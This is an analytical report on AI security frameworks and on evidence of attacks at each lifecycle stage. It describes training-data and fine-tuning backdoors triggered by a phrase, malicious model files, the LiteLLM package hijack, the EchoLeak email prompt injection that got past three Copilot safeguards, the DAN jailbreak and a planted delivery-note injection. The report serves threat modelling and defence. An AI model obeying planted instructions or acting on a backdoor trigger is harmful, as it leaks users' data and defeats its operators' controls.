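The current (2025) version of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists weaknesses in applications built on large language models, such as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain vulnerabilities and leakage of the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). OWASP publishes a separate list for agentic applications.

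OWASP's list of ten is short enough for a development team to read in an afternoon, and Kiribuchi and colleagues praise its clear, practical guidance. But each entry is broad, and OWASP does not set out the attacker's tactics and techniques in detail, so the list offers little help in reconstructing an attack. The LLM list is also most useful at integration and operation, when developers are building and running an application, and less useful to an organisation that trains its own models. The ranking is for the industry as a whole, so an insurer that holds medical records might reasonably rank disclosure of sensitive information first.

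Google's SAIF lists 15 risks and maps them to the components of an AI system. Version 2.0 added risks from agents. SAIF also distinguishes the model's creator from its consumer, which helps when several organisations share responsibility. The insurer is a consumer of the model it downloads, but once its engineers fine-tune that model on old claims, it is arguably a creator too and would need to consider both sets of duties. Batzolis and colleagues note that SAIF, like ATLAS, leaves out decommissioning.

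ETSI EN 304 223, published in 2025, groups 13 principles under five lifecycle phases. Each principle has provisions that set out duties rather than describe attacks. Unlike ATLAS and SAIF, the standard also covers a system's end of life. But Batzolis and colleagues consider it high-level policy guidance because it does not analyse the threats to each stage separately.

Arranging material by lifecycle has its own drawback, which Kiribuchi and colleagues describe in another document, Japan's AI Quality Management Guideline. The guideline follows the development process, so its explanation of any single attack is scattered over many subsections, and readers have to piece it together themselves.

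### A lifecycle of 32 stages

Batzolis and colleagues argue that existing lifecycles follow either the engineers' workflow or the regulators' logic, and so combine activities that face different threats. Their own model, designed for large language models, has four layers:

- *Data* (six stages): sourcing, preprocessing, versioning and labelling data, generating synthetic data, and recording where data came from.
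- *Model* (nine stages): acquisition, initial training, supervised fine-tuning, alignment, optimisation, evaluation, packaging, signing and red teaming.
- *Distribution* (five stages): the registry that holds the model, the distribution channel, software dependencies, updates, and records of the model's components and origin.
- *Application* (twelve stages): everything from serving the model to users through retrieval, monitoring and control of agents' permissions to decommissioning.

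Thirteen of the 32 are new as separate stages, although the activities themselves, such as red teaming, are familiar.

A new stage begins where a change in who has access, what they have access to or how they reach it makes a material difference to security. Batzolis and colleagues divide possible attackers into outsiders, insiders, intermediaries in the supply chain and end users. End users count separately from outsiders because they have legitimate accounts. Keeping strangers off the insurer's network does not stop a customer from typing a malicious instruction into the claims assistant.

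The rule separates, for example, supervised fine-tuning from preference-based alignment. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference-based alignment, people rank alternative responses. Developers then train a reward model to predict the rankings, and train the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Batzolis and colleagues treat the poisoning of fine-tuning and the poisoning of alignment as separate stages because the people, material and method differ. Someone who curates data could poison fine-tuning by planting malicious instructions in the training pairs. Someone who ranks responses or trains the reward model could poison alignment by corrupting the rankings or putting a backdoor in the reward model. An investigator who thought of both stages as "fine-tuning" might search the instruction data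 thoroughly and never look at the rankings.

This is convincing for a large developer with separate teams. At a small company, one contractor might both write the responses and rank them, so only the material would separate the stages. Batzolis and colleagues call their rule a guiding heuristic rather than a formal procedure, so other analysts could apply it carefully and get a number other than 32.

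The extra stages are most useful where a check at one stage would miss a problem that appears at the next. For example, a model can seem harmless at full precision but behave differently after quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. A company that runs its safety tests before compressing the model has not tested the version it deploys. Treating optimisation as a separate stage makes it clear whether testing comes before or after compression.

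Batzolis and colleagues add twelve operational functions and nine categories of governance to the 32 stages, for a total of 53 units. The operational functions are listed separately from the stages because one break-in there can affect many stages. An attacker who controls the automated pipeline that builds and releases a model could insert a poisoned version, falsify the test records, switch off the safety filters and silence the alerts. Batzolis and colleagues accept that 53 units are a lot to work with and suggest that organisations begin with the four layers.

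Using their governance categories, Batzolis and colleagues mapped provisions from the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 to the layers. Ten of the eleven provisions for data and model development shape decisions, such as which data to collect, while all 22 provisions for later points require evidence, such as documentation and logs. A company could therefore produce every document required at release without anyone outside having checked its choice of training data. The counts cover only a selection of provisions, which Batzolis and colleagues classified themselves. They expect other analysts to place some differently, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

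Batzolis and colleagues derived the model by analysing earlier frameworks and research, and have not tested it on a body of incidents. They map three kinds of attack to its stages, but only as illustrations, and plan a companion study of how known security concerns fit. Their comparison with twelve other frameworks and studies has the same weakness as Cisco's, because its columns correspond to the gaps they set out to fill. It also lists the new model's evidence base as "Mixed", although they describe their method as analytical rather than empirical.

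### One malicious file in six frameworks

Suppose the insurer's engineers download a model from a public hub, and the file contains hostile code that runs when they load it. Investigators have found such files, and Cisco's supply chain list puts them under file formats. The table below shows where the other frameworks place this event, though the OWASP and Google rows are inferences from how those frameworks are arranged.

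| Framework | Where the event belongs | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Up to five entries, from hiding the code to taking over the machine | The attacker's steps, the evidence for them and some mitigations |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | No entry for the method; supply chain attacks are the nearest heading | Related attacks on what a model has learned |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Supply chain vulnerabilities | That outside components are among the ten leading risks |
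| Google SAIF | A risk to the model component, with the insurer as consumer | Whether the creator or the consumer has to act |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The duty of developers to publish hashes for shared components | How to check that a file is the one its developer released |
| Batzolis and colleagues | Stages 2.7 to 3.2, from packaging to distribution | The handovers at which someone could have caught the file |

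In their mapping, Kiribuchi and colleagues found no entry for code injection in NIST's taxonomy but two in ATLAS. The gap follows from NIST's narrower scope, which leaves out attacks on the surrounding platform. The same file could still contain a backdoor in its parameters, and NIST would be the better reference for that. ETSI's hashes, like any checksum, would not help if the publisher wrote the hostile code.

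ATLAS gives the fullest account. It is quickest to follow through D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, which reproduces the ATLAS entries cited here. The attacker first hides code in a model file (*Embed Malware*, AML.T0018.002) and uploads the file to the hub (*Publish Poisoned Models*, AML.T0058). The insurer then downloads it (*Model*, AML.T0010.003, a variant of supply chain compromise), and the code runs as the file loads (*Unsafe AI Artifacts*, AML.T0011.000). If the attacker gains full control of the machine, *AI Artifacts* (AML.T0112.001) also applies.

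If the attacker had first published a harmless model and added the code in a later update, MITRE ATLAS's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* (AML.T0109) would also apply. This trick works because people examine a component more closely when they adopt it than when they update it. Batzolis and colleagues make updates a separate stage for much the same reason.

The maturity labels are inconsistent along this sequence. PromptRiskDB labels publishing the model, the supply chain compromise and the unsafe file "realized", but it labels *AI Artifacts* "feasible", even though that entry also describes hostile code in Pickle files. The difference may arise because full control of a machine is a stronger claim than running some code on it, though in practice running code is often enough to take control. A company that filtered the matrix for realized techniques would see how the attack works but miss the entry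 for its worst result.

The choice of entry also affects which defences a reader finds. PromptRiskDB lists two mitigations for the supply chain entry: using several different models together, and testing an acquired model for backdoors. Neither stops code that runs when the model is loaded. Testing could even trigger that code, because the tester has to load the file, so it would need to be done on an isolated machine. The entry for unsafe artifacts has six mitigations, including a bill of materials that lists an AI system's components. An engineer who stopped at the first matching entry would find advice for a different problem. D3FEND does not yet solve this, because MITRE has not yet defined the links between defences and any of these techniques.

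Even a lifecycle with 32 stages doesn't place the event at a single stage. Batzolis and colleagues assign attacks of this kind on Hugging Face to a range that covers packaging, signing, red teaming, the registry and distribution. This is useful to the hub and the model's maker because it separates a file that was malicious when its maker packaged it from one that somebody replaced on the hub. It is less useful to the insurer, because the insurer's chance to stop the file came when its engineers acquired the model, and acquisition (stage 2.1) is outside the range.

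## At which stages have AI systems been compromised?

The clearest evidence of real attacks is at the distribution stage. People have uploaded malicious model files to public hubs, and in March 2026 attackers added password-stealing code to a popular AI software package. The best evidence for the data stage is a laboratory experiment. For the application stage, it is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and reported. Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw.

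These kinds of evidence roughly match the maturity levels in ATLAS (realized, feasible and demonstrated). The four layers that Batzolis and colleagues use (data, model, distribution and application) are a convenient way to order the evidence.

### Data: an experiment with 250 documents

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison under this assumption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

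The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text, designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, to test whether clean text dilutes the poison. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

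Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 600 times as much text. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack, and 250 or more documents produced a rise of over 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherently.

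Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, but Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. In a second experiment, they made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. It is still unclear how many documents it would take to teach a more complicated behaviour, such as approving every claim from one clinic, or whether 250 would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

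Developers train a model further before they release it, and this might remove a backdoor. Extra training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish. They also controlled the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get documents past a developer's filters. They cite earlier research which estimated that an attacker could potentially alter up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. This estimate makes planting documents plausible, but it is not a record of an attack.

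### Model: tampering in training and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, with a more harmful effect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger accompanied them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

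They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Although the service was live, this was an experiment rather than an attack on OpenAI's customers, because the researchers supplied the data and poisoned only their own version of the model.

Compromises outside research are harder to establish. Companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers could infiltrate those contractors. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning the public web. Smith and Ingram cite real discoveries of malware in model files, but for intruders who alter a model's parameters, they cite research papers and say only that attackers could do it. This evidence is not enough to tell how often anyone has tampered with a company's training.

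Such tampering would be hard to undo. Batzolis and colleagues argue that a compromise in the model layer spreads to every later layer, and that controls added at deployment can seldom remedy it. If the insurer reinstalled its claims assistant from scratch with the same model, the backdoor would still be there. They base their argument on analysis rather than on incidents.

### Distribution: malicious files and a hijacked package

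Investigators found malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and Smith and Ingram report that such files were still turning up there in early 2025. The later files exploited the same weakness in the Pickle format, despite new mechanisms meant to prevent this. Smith and Ingram blame a shortage of alternative formats and an AI community that cares more about model performance than security.

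Compatibility with old files is another cause. The Keras library gained a "safe mode" for loading models, but newer versions still load files from older versions in the unsafe way, so a company that keeps its software up to date can still be exposed.

Malicious files found on a hub are better evidence of real attackers than an experiment is, because somebody had to upload each one. But their presence does not prove that anyone loaded them, so the figure of more than 100 models for early 2024 does not measure the number of victims.

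The attack on LiteLLM, a software library that lets a program use many models through one interface, did reach victims. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the library on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched machines for database passwords, login keys and cloud credentials, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

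LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner used in the project's release process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that started with Trivy on 19 March. The campaign reached another package, telnyx, on 27 March.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the index arrives as new packages, often with names similar to those of popular ones. The fake torchtriton package of 2022 also relied on another package's name. The LiteLLM attackers instead added malware to a genuine package that people already used. Any publishing credentials the malware stole could help them hijack more packages.

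The attackers appear to have uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and the project's maintainers found no malicious code in its public repository. Reviewing the source code there would therefore not have kept the insurer from installing the malware.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and says it blocked them 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. Neither explains the difference. LiteLLM advises treating any installation up to 16:00 UTC as suspect, more than five hours after the first upload, so that longer period is safer for a company checking its records.

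The number of downloads also differs from the number of victims, because an automated system that reinstalls its software is counted each time. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. People who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected, because it specifies the exact version of each package to install.

One confirmed victim was Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told the press that it was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Fortune (2026) noted unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web,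 2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor. If the reports of exposed data are right, an attack on software distribution compromised confidentiality at the data stage.

### Application: EchoLeak and attacks on deployed systems

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it and send confidential information to the attacker's server. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything.

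The attack worked because Copilot combined text from strangers with text from inside the company, and the model could treat either as instructions. Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe three safeguards that failed in turn:

- a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions;
- a filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers;
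- a rule limiting which websites the chat window could contact.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The score measures how severe an attack could have been and does not indicate whether one happened.

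Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in production. That wording is too strong for a demonstration, since they also say Microsoft prevented harm by patching the flaw before it was made public. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison calls the method an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

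Willison argues that the danger arises whenever a system has access to private data, reads text from an attacker and has some way to send data out. The insurer's claims assistant would meet all three conditions, because it can open the claims database, reads letters from claimants and is connected to email.

Users have also defeated the controls on deployed assistants. Reddy and Gujral mention the "DAN" jailbreak, which used role-play to get past ChatGPT's content filters. The users were allowed to use ChatGPT but not to switch off its rules, so whether this is a compromise depends on how strictly one defines authorised control.

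LiteLLM is a clearer case of a real attack on application software. Companies use it as a gateway between their applications and AI models, and both malicious versions carried hostile code in the gateway itself. The attackers needed only conventional malware, not prompt injection, as Smith and Ingram would expect.

### A count of 529 software flaws

Individual cases cannot show how common problems are at each stage. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* by collecting publicly reported flaws in the software used to build and run language models.

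Wang and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for relevant open-source projects. To qualify, a project needed more than 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity), an update within the past year and more than 30 reported issues. They then gathered 4,157 reports from public databases, security companies and huntr, a site that rewards people for finding flaws in AI software. They removed duplicates, irrelevant reports and anything from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They read the remaining 597 reports and kept 529, which concerned 77 projects.

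The study gives the number of lifecycle stages as 12 in its abstract and 13 in its description of the method. It groups them into three layers:

| Layer | Projects | Flaws | Average per project | Software with the most flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 9 | 38 (7.2%) | 4.2 | Tools for retrieving documents (21) |
| Model | 31 | 226 (42.7%) | 7.3 | Logging and operations tools (124) |
| Application | 37 | 266 (50.3%) | 7.2 | Applications and user interfaces (210) |

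The flaws add up to 530, one too many. The application layer's components add up to 265, so the error is probably there.

The application layer has half the flaws largely because it has almost half the projects. It has no more flaws per project than the model layer. The study also has no layer for distribution, the stage with the clearest evidence of real attacks.

The name "model layer" is misleading because it refers to software for training, running and monitoring models. More than half of the flaws in this layer are in logging and operations tools, and a high count does not mean that anyone has altered a model's parameters. Across all three layers, 431 of the 529 flaws are of kinds found in any software, such as poor access control. The other 98 are specific to language models, including 28 cases of unsafe loading of model files and 24 in which prompt injection leads to a further attack,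 such as running code.

Wang and colleagues searched the internet for services running 21 of the affected projects and found 63,243 that responded. Judging by version numbers, 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three projects (Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify) accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services. These figures don't show how many services attackers had compromised.

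The selection rules excluded closed commercial products, so the count does not include EchoLeak. It also leaves out less popular projects and flaws that companies fixed without telling anyone.

### Why counts by stage mislead

These percentages reflect what people can detect and report as well as where the risks are. An insurer that used them to divide its security budget would mistakenly spend very little on protecting its data.

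Poisoning is hard to detect because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the usual tests can miss a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger. By contrast, PyPI received the first of 13 reports about LiteLLM 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. A tally of known incidents would therefore include the LiteLLM attack within a day but might never include a successful poisoning.

Software flaws also receive public identifiers, which makes them easy to count. An identifier normally applies to a product and its affected versions. EchoLeak received one, CVE-2025-32711, although its record in the GCVE database has only a dash instead of a version number. A poisoned web page or a corrupted set of human ratings fits this system badly because it is not a product with versions. Wang and colleagues searched by project name, so they probably would not have found either kind of compromise.

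Researchers can report flaws only in the parts of AI systems they can examine. Of the 529 flaws, 348 came from huntr, where anyone can earn a reward for finding flaws in open-source code. Few outsiders can inspect a developer's training data or reward model, so Souly and colleagues had to train their own models. Batzolis and colleagues found that regulators also see less of the development stages than of other stages.

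Some events also belong to several stages. In the LiteLLM attack, the malicious upload happened in distribution, Wang and colleagues classify LiteLLM as application software, and Mercor may have lost training data. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025), another study that sorts software by lifecycle phase, assigned each package to a single phase, though some span several. Such a count depends on which phase the researchers choose for those packages.

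Classifying flaws consistently also takes practice. Two researchers labelled the flaws for Wang and colleagues by stage, cause and other features. Their agreement was initially 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.91 after they discussed the guidelines and refined the definitions.

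## How are the frameworks used before an incident?

Before an incident, teams use the frameworks to model threats, choose tests and rehearse attacks, so that they can work out which attacks their own system is vulnerable to. They can't learn this from counts of past flaws. The frameworks also give engineers, lawyers and auditors the same names for the same problems.

### Threat modelling at OpenClaw

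Threat modelling means going through a system's parts and working out how someone could attack each one. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on its user's computer and accounts, has published its own threat model. Users message the agent through services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can extend it with "skills", add-ons from a marketplace called ClawHub.

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* begins with the system rather than with attacks. The parts in scope include the agent itself, the gateway that receives and routes messages, the links to messaging services, ClawHub and any MCP servers. The project's maintainers then draw five trust boundaries, which are places where the system has to decide how far to trust something:

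- *Channel access*: who may send the agent messages.
- *Session isolation*: what keeps one person's conversation apart from another's.
- *Tool execution*: where the agent's commands run, by default in a sandbox that separates them from the rest of the computer.
- *External content*: the web pages and emails that the agent reads.
- *Supply chain*: the skills that come from ClawHub.

The maintainers use ATLAS in the next step, where they list 22 threats under nine of its tactics. These headings are useful prompts because a team that has thought only about break-ins will reach "persistence" and have to consider how an intruder might keep their access.

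OpenClaw's entry for indirect prompt injection, under *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, describes its current defence, which wraps outside text in randomly generated markers and adds a security notice. The maintainers concede that the wrapper is only "soft guidance" to the model, which a persistent attacker can eventually get past, and they recommend handling wrapped text in a separate execution context. For direct injection, they say that ordinary attacks on the recommended models succeed only a few per cent of the time. Attackers who adapt to the defences still succeed more than 80% of the time, even against the best defences.

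Thirteen of the 22 threats also have ratings for likelihood and impact, which lead to an overall risk level. Five of them show how this works, and where it goes wrong:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a malicious skill | High | Critical | Critical |
| A skill steals credentials | Medium | Critical | Critical |
| An attacker runs commands on the user's computer | Medium | Critical | High |
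| An attacker exhausts computing resources or credit | High | Medium | High |
| A skill evades ClawHub's moderation | High | Medium | Medium |

The same likelihood and impact produce different levels in two places. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model*, medium likelihood with critical impact should give "High", except that a full system compromise is always "Critical". That exception might explain the rating for stolen credentials, but the maintainers give a lower priority to an attacker who can run any command on a computer, which is at least as full a compromise.

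The maintainers also join threats into chains. In one chain, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past moderation and collects the user's credentials. Evading moderation has only a medium rating by itself, but the credential theft, which is rated critical, depends on it.

The most urgent proposals are to run skills in a sandbox and to check the output before the agent takes a sensitive action. Less urgent ones include encrypting stored login tokens and limiting how many messages one sender can submit.

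In February, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026) said that ClawHub's moderation rules checked a skill's name, description and file paths but not its code. ClawHub now scans the code as well, has a language model review it, and can send it to the malware scanner VirusTotal. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* therefore rates the remaining risk from malicious skills as "High", down from "Critical". The risk is still high because skills run with all the agent's privileges.

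The ratings table, however, has not changed since February. Perhaps the maintainers rate each threat as if there were no defences, but they don't explain this. A manager who tracked only the table would conclude that the new scanning had achieved nothing.

The threat model lists changing an agent's configuration as a threat, but it leaves this threat out of the ratings table and puts the remedy in the least urgent group, on the grounds that an attacker would need local access. That priority deserves another look because MITRE (2026) later found that this technique was among the common ones in its investigations of OpenClaw.

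The links to ATLAS techniques are the weakest part. The maintainers file running commands, exhausting resources and sending offensive messages under "Erode AI Model Integrity", though none of these alters the model. Because the maintainers assign the labels, contributors don't need to know ATLAS, which makes it easier to report a threat. The poor labels do little harm inside the project, where people can read the full entries, but they would mislead an outsider who compared OpenClaw with other systems by ATLAS identifier.

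Different frameworks can produce similar findings. Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, examined the same code with MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers. His first entry is prompt injection through WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord, and he rates it critical, as OpenClaw's maintainers do.

### Choosing what to test

A threat model usually contains more than a team has time to test. Chang and colleagues propose a way to narrow it down using Cisco's list:

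1. Decide what the business most needs to protect, taking into account its appetite for risk, its industry, its legal duties and the design of the system.
2. Choose the attackers' objectives that threaten those things.
3. Find the techniques that serve these objectives, and use reports of recent attacks to pick out the likely ones.
4. Start with the techniques that existing measures handle worst. These may be techniques with no measure against them, techniques that get around the current measures, or techniques that combine several routes of attack.

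For example, a shop might have a customer service assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. (This example is not from Cisco's report.) The shop wants to protect its money and its customers' addresses, but it can tolerate an occasional clumsy answer. The three most relevant attacker objectives are data privacy violations, action-space and integration abuse, and privilege compromise.

Suppose customers must log in and code outside the model limits each refund to the price paid, but the assistant uses a database account that can open every order.

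| Entry in Cisco's list | Test | Existing measure | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling (AISubtech-8.2.3) | Log in as one customer and ask for the address on another's order | None after login | High |
| Permission Escalation via Delegation (AISubtech-14.2.1) | Get the assistant to refund another customer's order to the tester | None after login | High |
| Parameter Manipulation (AISubtech-12.1.1) | Ask for a refund larger than the price paid | Limit enforced in code | Low |

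This plan can miss relevant attacks. For example, an attacker could write instructions in an order's delivery note, which the assistant reads when it looks up the order. Cisco lists this technique, indirect prompt injection, under goal hijacking, which is not one of the three objectives the shop chose. A team that looked only under those three would never try it. Because Cisco lists each technique under only one objective, the team also has to search the rest of the list in the third step.

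The fourth step also has a problem, because a team often can't know how well a measure works until it has tested it. For example, if the code checks each refund separately, a customer could get around the seemingly solid limit on refunds by asking for the full price twice. The low-priority test would therefore be worth a few minutes too.

The results also need careful scoring. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) notes that an attack's success rate varies between sessions, so a single run proves little. It adds that the prompts must suit the application, since testing a banking chatbot with questions about something else may give a misleading score. The shop should therefore repeat each test with realistic requests. It should also check whether the refund went through, because an assistant can issue a refund and then write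 a polite refusal.

### Rehearsing an attack

Individual tests of this kind do not show whether anyone would notice a real attack. Srivastava and colleagues cite a Software Engineering Institute report, which found that most red teaming of generative AI focuses on jailbreaks and other attacks on the model and includes little threat modelling. Red teams in conventional cybersecurity also emulate known attackers, copying their behaviour through several stages of an intrusion.

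MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense is trying to bring emulation to AI systems, which Sundar (2025) named as one of the Center's aims in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the Secure AI project had produced guidance and an initial set of code. The first scenarios use prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The code consists of playbooks for Ansible, a tool that runs a written list of tasks on one or more computers, so a team can repeat the same exercise with a different model.

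The choice of model can make a large difference. OpenClaw's maintainers cite a 2026 public contest in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the shop switched models to save money, its earlier results might no longer apply.

To rehearse the delivery-note attack, the shop could run a copy of its assistant with invented customers and orders. The team would plant an instruction in a note, ask a routine question about that order and see whether the assistant issued a refund. It would then check whether the logs recorded the note's text and whether the fraud team received an alert. Even if the model ignored the instruction, the exercise might reveal that the system had not logged the attempt.

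Cunningham and Dotter say that the Center planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's platform for automating such exercises. They report no results from running the scenarios, so their account does not show whether the method improves defences.

Exercises often pair ATLAS with ATT&CK because attacks on AI systems usually extend beyond the AI itself. ATLAS covers attacks such as prompt injection that ATT&CK's standard matrices leave out, according to TFiR's *MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK Navigator*, an interview with an adviser at the security company Akamai. Teams can use the ATT&CK Navigator tool to check their defences against the methods of particular criminal groups.

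Suppose an injected instruction makes the shop's assistant reveal a database password, and the intruder uses it to log in and copy the customer records. An exercise planned around the model might end once the password appears, and one planned around the network might begin with the password already stolen, without examining how the intruder got it. Most of ATLAS's tactics come from ATT&CK, so a team can put the attack on the assistant and the database theft on one timeline without translating between the two frameworks.

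### A common vocabulary for engineers, lawyers and auditors

Mapping the framework's entries to legal requirements is meant to connect the work of engineers, lawyers and auditors. When an engineer reports "training data poisoning", a lawyer wants to know which legal duty it affects, and an auditor wants to see evidence of what the company did about it.

The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act says high-risk AI systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The technical measures must suit the risks and circumstances, and the article names several problems they should address where appropriate. Chang and colleagues give only two relevant objectives as examples. The table below attempts a closer match between the problems named in Article 15(5) and Cisco's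 full list. The matches are illustrative, not official.

| Problem named in the article | Nearest entries in Cisco's list | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Data or model poisoning | Training Data Poisoning; Backdoors and Trojans | Good, though the two are under different objectives |
| Model evasion | Adversarial Evasion | Doubtful |
| Confidentiality attacks | Data Privacy Violations; Model Theft / Extraction | Good |
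| Model flaws | No single entry | A flaw is a weakness, and Cisco mostly lists attacks |

Cisco's evasion entries are a doubtful match for the requirement, even though both use the word. Researchers usually take "evasion" to mean an input designed to make a model err, such as the altered photograph of a school bus. Judging by their names, Cisco's entries mostly cover attacks that adapt to a particular agent, environment or defence. A compliance officer who matched the two by name could record the requirement as covered when no one had tested the model on altered inputs.

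Even a good match only identifies a subject. It does not show that the company has a measure in place, that the measure works or that it is proportionate to the risk. A list of attacks also cannot be used to determine whether a system counts as high-risk, and Article 15(5) applies only if it does. Cisco's report includes a disclaimer that users must assess for themselves whether they comply with the law.

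A mapping can also link an attack to a law that imposes no security duty on the company. Chang and colleagues connect goal hijacking with the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires countries to criminalize unauthorized access and interference with data or systems. This could help a lawyer decide whether to call the police, but it would not help an engineer decide what to build.

Cisco sometimes claims too much for its mappings. When Chang and colleagues announced the link with the AIUC-1 standard for agents, they wrote that three of the standard's requirements mean direct prompt injection is "actively mitigated". An auditor who confirmed that a company meets all three would still need the test results to learn how often the attack succeeds.

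### Evidence of adoption

OpenClaw's use of ATLAS is the best documented, because its threat model is public and shows where ATLAS shaped the work. Cisco uses its own framework in its AI Defense product, but that isn't evidence of demand from anyone else.

Many more organisations have contributed to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter's list includes Citigroup, Lloyds Banking Group, Siemens and HCA Healthcare. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report*, Secure AI is the largest project in the Center's history, with 17 members. These organisations evidently thought the work worth supporting, but that doesn't mean their own security teams use ATLAS to plan tests.

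Some contributors, like Zenity, sell security products and stand to gain from the attention. Trend Micro submitted a case study to ATLAS about the poisoning of a cloud-hosted model, and says the case study is based on a real attack.

Vendors' figures are harder to interpret. Cisco advertises that AI Defense tests models against more than 200 "threat subcategories", well above the 112 sub-techniques in the taxonomy as first published. To interpret this number, a customer would need to know how many attacks the product tries in each subcategory and what counts as a successful attack.

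Thoughtworks, which has no such product at stake, is more cautious about ATLAS. In April 2026 it rated ATLAS "Assess", its label for things it considers worth exploring but does not recommend for general adoption.

None of this evidence comes from an independent survey of how widely the frameworks are used or whether they help. The closest is Cisco's own research, in which only 29% of companies said they were fully equipped to deal with AI threats. This suggests that companies need help, but it does not show how many use a taxonomy or whether those that do are better protected.

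## How does a team work backward from an incident?

After an incident, a team starts with a single harmful event, rather than a list of possible attacks, and has to find out what led to it. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) point out in *Attack Flow* that the evidence arrives as alerts, logs and case notes, and that even a correct list of techniques does not show how one action made the next possible. Attack Flow, a tool from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lets a team draw an attack as a connected sequence of actions and conditions. Version 4, released in July 2026, supports ATLAS, so one diagram can include both an attack on an AI agent and the network break-in that followed.

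### The method in six steps

Suppose the insurer discovers that its claims assistant has emailed a customer's medical report to a stranger. The team could work backward like this:

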